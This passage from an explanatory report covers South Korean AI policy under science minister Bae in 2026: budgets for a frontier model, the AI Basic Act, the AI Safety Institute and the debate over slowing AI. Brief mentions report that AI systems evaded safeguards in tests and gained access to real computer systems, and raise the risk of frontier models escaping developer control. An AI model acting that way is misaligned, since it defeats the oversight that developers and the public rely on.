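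Companies had little more information than the opposition did. In mid-October, Yoo Sun-hee (2026) complained in *4.7 trillion won for frontier AI, but still no blueprint* that the government had not explained how it would choose the developer or what support it would offer. Bae said on 23 October that he had not decided whether to set up a special-purpose company to receive the investment.

### What the December budget left

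The money for the frontier model was to come from the Future Response Fund, a new fund for investing extra revenue from the chip boom, according to Edaily's *Government to invest 4.7 trillion won in a Korean frontier AI model* (2026). The project was vulnerable because the fund was the most disputed part of the budget. Na Kyung-won, a People Power Party lawmaker, wanted to scrap the fund and argued that the government should use the extra revenue to pay off debt.

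On 2 December, the parties agreed to keep the Future Response Fund but cut its planned spending from 45.4 trillion to 39 trillion won, and the Assembly then passed a total budget of 825 trillion won by 181 votes to 34 (Park Yoon-ho, *Record 825 trillion won budget passes the National Assembly*, 2026). Much of the 6.4 trillion won cut came from moving eleven programmes, including a child allowance and grants for marriages and births, to the general budget or other funds (Edaily, *Future Response Fund spending falls by 6.4 trillion won*, 2026).

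Funding for the frontier project barely changed. The ministry's AI budget stayed at 9.4 trillion won, and Kim Dong-won reports 4.6 trillion for the GPUs, data and specialists needed to start work on a world-class model. Earlier reports usually gave 4.7 trillion, but the difference is probably rounding, since the September items add up to 4.675 trillion and Korean reporters were already using both figures in October.

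The Assembly reduced the government's freedom to change the fund's spending without a vote, so Bae may find it harder to add money later if 10,000 GPUs aren't enough. The ministry planned to invite bids as soon as the budget passed and to choose the developer as early as February 2027, using the results of the sovereign model project's third evaluation.

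## What happened to AI regulation and safety policy under Bae?

The AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on AI, took effect on 22 January 2026, six months after Bae became minister. The National Assembly had passed it in December 2024, so its main duties were already set when he took office, and he had to implement them. Most changes since then promote the use of AI and add few restrictions. In September 2026 Bae rejected a call from the heads of leading American AI companies to slow down, and promised faster development with stronger safeguards.

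### What the Act requires

The Act applies to companies that develop AI and to companies that build someone else's AI into their own products, according to Lee Kwang-wook, a lawyer at the Korean firm Hwawoo. An online shop that offers customers a chatbot based on another company's language model therefore has duties under the Act, but a company whose staff only use a chatbot to summarise internal documents does not.

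Some duties concern "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. Software that decides or heavily influences who gets a loan, a job or medical treatment may qualify. A company has to check whether its product is high-impact before offering it, and can ask the science ministry for an official answer if it can't tell.

Providers of high-impact or generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound) must tell users beforehand that the product runs on AI. They must also label what generative AI produces, and the label must be clearer when artificial sound, images or video could pass for real. Lee Kwang-wook notes exceptions for products that obviously use AI and for a company's internal work. The law also has a category for advanced AI, defined mainly by the amount of computation.

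In July 2026, Bae told the head of UNESCO that South Korea was the first country to put such a law into force, Jung Yong-chul reported. The next day, Edaily called South Korea the second, since the European Union had already passed one. Bae's claim is easier to defend for particular duties, because the EU's labelling rules began to apply only in August 2026 and it has postponed its rules for AI used in hiring and credit scoring until December 2027.

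### Amendments and complaints

An amended Act and enforcement decree took effect on 21 July 2026. Public bodies must now consider AI products and services first when they buy, and the state must support people who have difficulty using AI. The ministry also now has a procedure for confirming that something counts as an AI product for public purchasing. Lee Kyung-tae reported that on 13 October the ministry announced the passage of another amendment, which requires data produced for AI training in government projects to go to a shared platform called AI Hub. These changes are useful to Korean AI companies and provide support for vulnerable groups, but none of them makes an AI system safer.

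Companies mainly complained that the original rules were unclear. The ministry published detailed guidelines and set up a support desk, which had received 461 online queries by late September. *Gaps in interpretation across the AI Basic Act* (Jo Byeo-ri, 2026) reports that 212 of these concerned the duty to inform users and label output. Companies were still unsure how to recognise high-impact AI.

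This confusion lends some support to delaying fines, as Bae favoured at his confirmation hearing. It is hard to justify fining a company for breaking a rule that the ministry is still explaining. But delay hurts people rejected by unfair hiring or lending systems, because companies have less reason to fix those systems.

The Federation of Korean Industries, which represents big business, asked for nineteen changes in October. According to Park Dong-hae, it objected that AI used only inside a company faced the same rules as services for customers. This seems to conflict with Lee Kwang-wook's account of the exceptions for internal work. The federation may have had high-impact systems in mind, but a general exemption for internal use would be hard to justify, because software that a company uses to choose its own employees can do serious harm without any customer seeing it.

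Lawmakers proposed both looser and stricter rules. Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *From managing high-risk AI to looser labelling rules*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. Kim Woo-young of the governing Democratic Party wanted to exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from the labelling rules. Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party wanted developers to add machine-readable labels and service providers to add visible ones. These bills address the questions companies were asking the support desk.

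Other bills would make the law stricter. Kim Sung-won, also of the People Power Party, proposed letting the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party wanted companies to set limits in advance on what AI agents may do, and to manage the risks of connecting them to outside systems. A bill from Jeon Jong-deok of the small Progressive Party would extend the high-impact category to AI that assigns work or manages employees. In early August, seven of the nine bills were before the Assembly's science committee and the other two were open for public comment.

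According to Jo Byeo-ri, Ha Jung-woo, the standing vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, promised on 6 November to set a common direction, centred on the AI Basic Act, for all ministries that write or amend AI-related laws. Companies would find the rules more predictable if he succeeds. The plan also gives the committee more influence over a matter that Bae's ministry handles.

A coalition of civil-society groups called a forum in Seoul for the same afternoon, titled "Stop the runaway AI". In the invitation, published by the Digital Justice Network, a Korean digital-rights group, the organisers objected to letting industry and government alone decide the direction of AI and wanted the rights of the people affected to come first. Jeon's bill on workplace AI is close to that demand, whereas the amendments that took effect in July mainly concern buying AI and helping people to use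 it.

### The AI Safety Institute

Bae also inherited the plan for a state AI Safety Institute from Yoon's government. In June 2026 the institute signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. They agreed to work on an international framework for evaluating AI security and to exchange technical information for tests suited to the Korean language and society, according to Prokerala's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI already had agreements with the American, British and Japanese institutes.

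Tests in Korean are useful because a model can refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language. But a memorandum is a weak tool, and the two sides announced their cooperation before settling its details. It also concerns a foreign company's models. The institute will have a harder job if the frontier AI project succeeds, because the state would then own part of the developer whose model its institute should test.

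### The security-focused model

Bae announced a Korean AI model for cybersecurity on 16 July 2026, at a policy briefing chaired by President Lee. The United States had just restricted exports of several advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5. Park Chan-kyong (2026) reported in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* that the restrictions were brief but exposed the risk of relying on foreign AI to defend the country against hackers.

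The plan is to train existing Korean models further on security data and examples of software vulnerabilities, so that they can find weaknesses before attackers do. Bae thought this was possible with current technology. He told reporters on 20 July that the public sector would start using the model before the end of the year. The government would then consider offering it to private companies late in 2026 or early in 2027.

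This is a much smaller undertaking than a frontier model, and it could be useful sooner. Government systems have plenty of ordinary weaknesses that a model could find without being the best in the world. But attackers may have better models than the defenders, and Bae warned that AI makes it easy to find and exploit vulnerabilities. A Korean model that is good at finding them will also need protection from misuse.

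Bae still listed the security model among his ministry's current programmes in September. It is safety policy only in a limited sense, because it protects computer systems from people who use AI to attack them but does not address whether a Korean frontier model would itself behave safely.

### "Speed responsibility"

The debate about slowing down began on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", according to a column in the *Electronic Times*. Amodei wanted to pace work on the most advanced models, without stopping AI development, so that safety research and methods of verification could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general idea. McKinney and Haggard (2026) wrote in *Why AI needs more time* that the company leaders had asked the American government to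 regulate them as well as to slow development.

Bae replied on 16 September in a social media post titled "What AI needs is not speed control but speed responsibility", which Ahn Se-jun reported at length. Bae began by acknowledging real problems, including the enormous investment race among leading companies, the way they obtain and use data, and unpredictable risks from high-impact AI. He also mentioned the dispute over distillation (training one model on another's output). Elsewhere he named deepfakes, cyberattacks, threats to privacy and changes to jobs.

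He mainly argued that a country already in the lead can risk slowing down, but one that is catching up and has to create new markets cannot. He added that the gap between countries with frontier AI close to human-level general intelligence and those without it would spread from technology to industry, the economy and national security. In his view, South Korea therefore had to keep going and move beyond language models to systems that understand what they see and can act on it in factories and other workplaces.

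He compared the policy to driving, saying the country should press the accelerator on research and industrial use but also needed working brakes. "Speed is competitiveness and safety is sustainability," he wrote, and said there was no need to choose between them.

Bae is right that the same slowdown would affect leaders and followers differently. But Amodei's proposal was about the most advanced models, and South Korea does not have one. If the American companies slowed down while Korean teams continued, the gap would shrink, which is what Bae wants. His argument is stronger against a general slowdown that also covered countries trying to reach the frontier, because South Korea would then have to stop before building the frontier model it was planning.

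The security argument is stronger, because the American export restrictions in July had shown that a country can lose access to foreign models. This is a reason for South Korea to have a capable model of its own, but it does not make that model less dangerous. Any risk that a frontier model could escape its developers' control would apply to a Korean model too.

That possibility was the main worry behind the debate, but the risks that Korean reporters quoted from Bae's post don't include it, unless he meant to count it among the unpredictable risks of high-impact AI. Omitting it would be strange, because three weeks later he urged the National Assembly to prepare for superintelligence.

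Bae's plans for AI safety were also less specific than his plans for AI development. He listed five efforts the government would continue: preparations for applying the AI Basic Act, the sovereign model project, AI for All, the security model and the frontier project. The Act is the only one of the five that restricts AI developers, and safety research gets a tiny share of the ministry's AI budget. Anadolu Ajansı's *South Korean science minister Bae* reported that President Donald Trump dismissed fears of uncontrollable AI as a conspiracy and said slowing down would help China. Bae, by contrast, accepted that the dangers were real, so it is fair to ask him for more detail about his safety plans.

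### What others proposed

Park Ji-hwan, who heads the Korean AI company ThinkforBL, suggested letting research continue while society decided separately how far people could use the results, with stricter conditions for riskier systems. He told Kim Dong-won that the country needed these standards alongside the technology. Park's proposal improves on Bae's formula because Bae wanted to accelerate industrial use as well as research, and a country that is behind in research does not have to rush AI into hospitals.

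Restrictions on use would not cover everything, however. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement signed by 22 political leaders, says that AI systems had recently got around the safeguards in tests and gained access to real computer systems. Such incidents can happen before anyone is allowed to use a model outside the laboratory, so a frontier developer would need rules for its research too.

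Kim Dong-hwan, chief executive of the AI company 42Maru, agreed with Bae about promoting industry and safety together. He wanted public debate on safety standards, a larger role for the AI Safety Institute and a Korean bid to host a United Nations AI hub. He believed South Korea should help write the international rules rather than simply follow those of foreign technology companies.

The National AI Strategy Committee held a seminar on slowing AI development on 1 October. Kim Sung-hoon, the head of Upstage, argued that if South Korea alone slowed down, it would become permanently dependent on foreign companies. He wanted Korea to acquire AI that can improve itself before considering a slowdown and safeguards in line with the rest of the world. Upstage was competing in the sovereign model project, so it had an obvious interest in continued development. Kim's proposal would also undo the balance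 in Bae's formula, because the safeguards would come after the most dangerous stage of development.

Choi Dae-seon, who directs an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, criticised current law most directly. According to Seo Hyo-bin, he said that its categories of high-impact AI and advanced AI defined by computation could not adequately manage frontier models, whose abilities are broad and hard to predict. A lending system has a known purpose that a regulator can check, but a frontier model can be used for almost anything. Kim Sung-won's bill on high-risk models addresses a similar gap, though his main concern is national security.

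Ha acknowledged at the seminar that the risks had increased. Park Jong-jin (2026), in *National AI Strategy Committee rules out slowing AI*, reports that the committee nevertheless decided against slowing down and proposed to build up frontier AI while improving verification and control even faster. This promise is more demanding than Bae's because it requires safety work to outpace development. Lee Han-ul, an executive at the AI security company AIM Intelligence, said it would require South Korea to be able to evaluate and control models independently, as well as cooperate with other countries.

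### What South Korea has signed

South Korea was not among the initial signatories of the Finnish president's statement on 21 September. The leaders who signed it called for mandatory testing before companies release frontier models, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could verify compliance. Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore were among the countries represented, and others could still join.

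South Korea had not joined the Paris Call either, a declaration on AI safety and security signed on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Japan, the United Kingdom and France, along with companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Neither this list nor a shorter one from Canada, reported in Anadolu Ajansı's *Some countries and technology companies sign declaration on AI safety*, includes South Korea or any Korean company. Canada said the declaration remained open to new signatories.

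The signatories promised common methods for evaluating frontier models, ways for developers to shut down their own models, and warnings to one another about serious incidents. Much of this resembles the "working brakes" Bae had asked for. The declaration also builds on safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, while Yoon was president. South Korea's absence does not prove that Bae or the government opposed the declaration. But joining would have been an easy way to put speed responsibility into practice, and Japan signed even though it also wants its own AI industry.

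The government was quicker to join agreements on other aspects of AI. In November it signed the San Francisco Declaration, an American-led agreement to protect sensitive AI technology from theft and illegal transfer by hostile powers. Park Jung-min reported that Japan, Australia, India and the United Kingdom had also signed. The declaration has little to do with how safely the signatories develop the technology. On 13 November South Korea told Türkiye, the host of that month's UN climate conference, that it would join the Antalya AI pledge, according to Kim Eun-jae. The science and climate ministries had been negotiating over the pledge until the day before.

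South Korea has been more prominent at the United Nations. It and the Netherlands sponsor a resolution on military uses of AI, which the UN adopted for a third year in 2026, according to Korea.net's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*. In October the president of the General Assembly appointed the South Korean ambassador, Cha Ji-hoon, and the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis to lead preparations for the 2027 Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The meeting will take place on 3 and 4 May, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). By then the ministry should have chosen its frontier developer, and other governments will be able to ask Cha what safeguards the project has.
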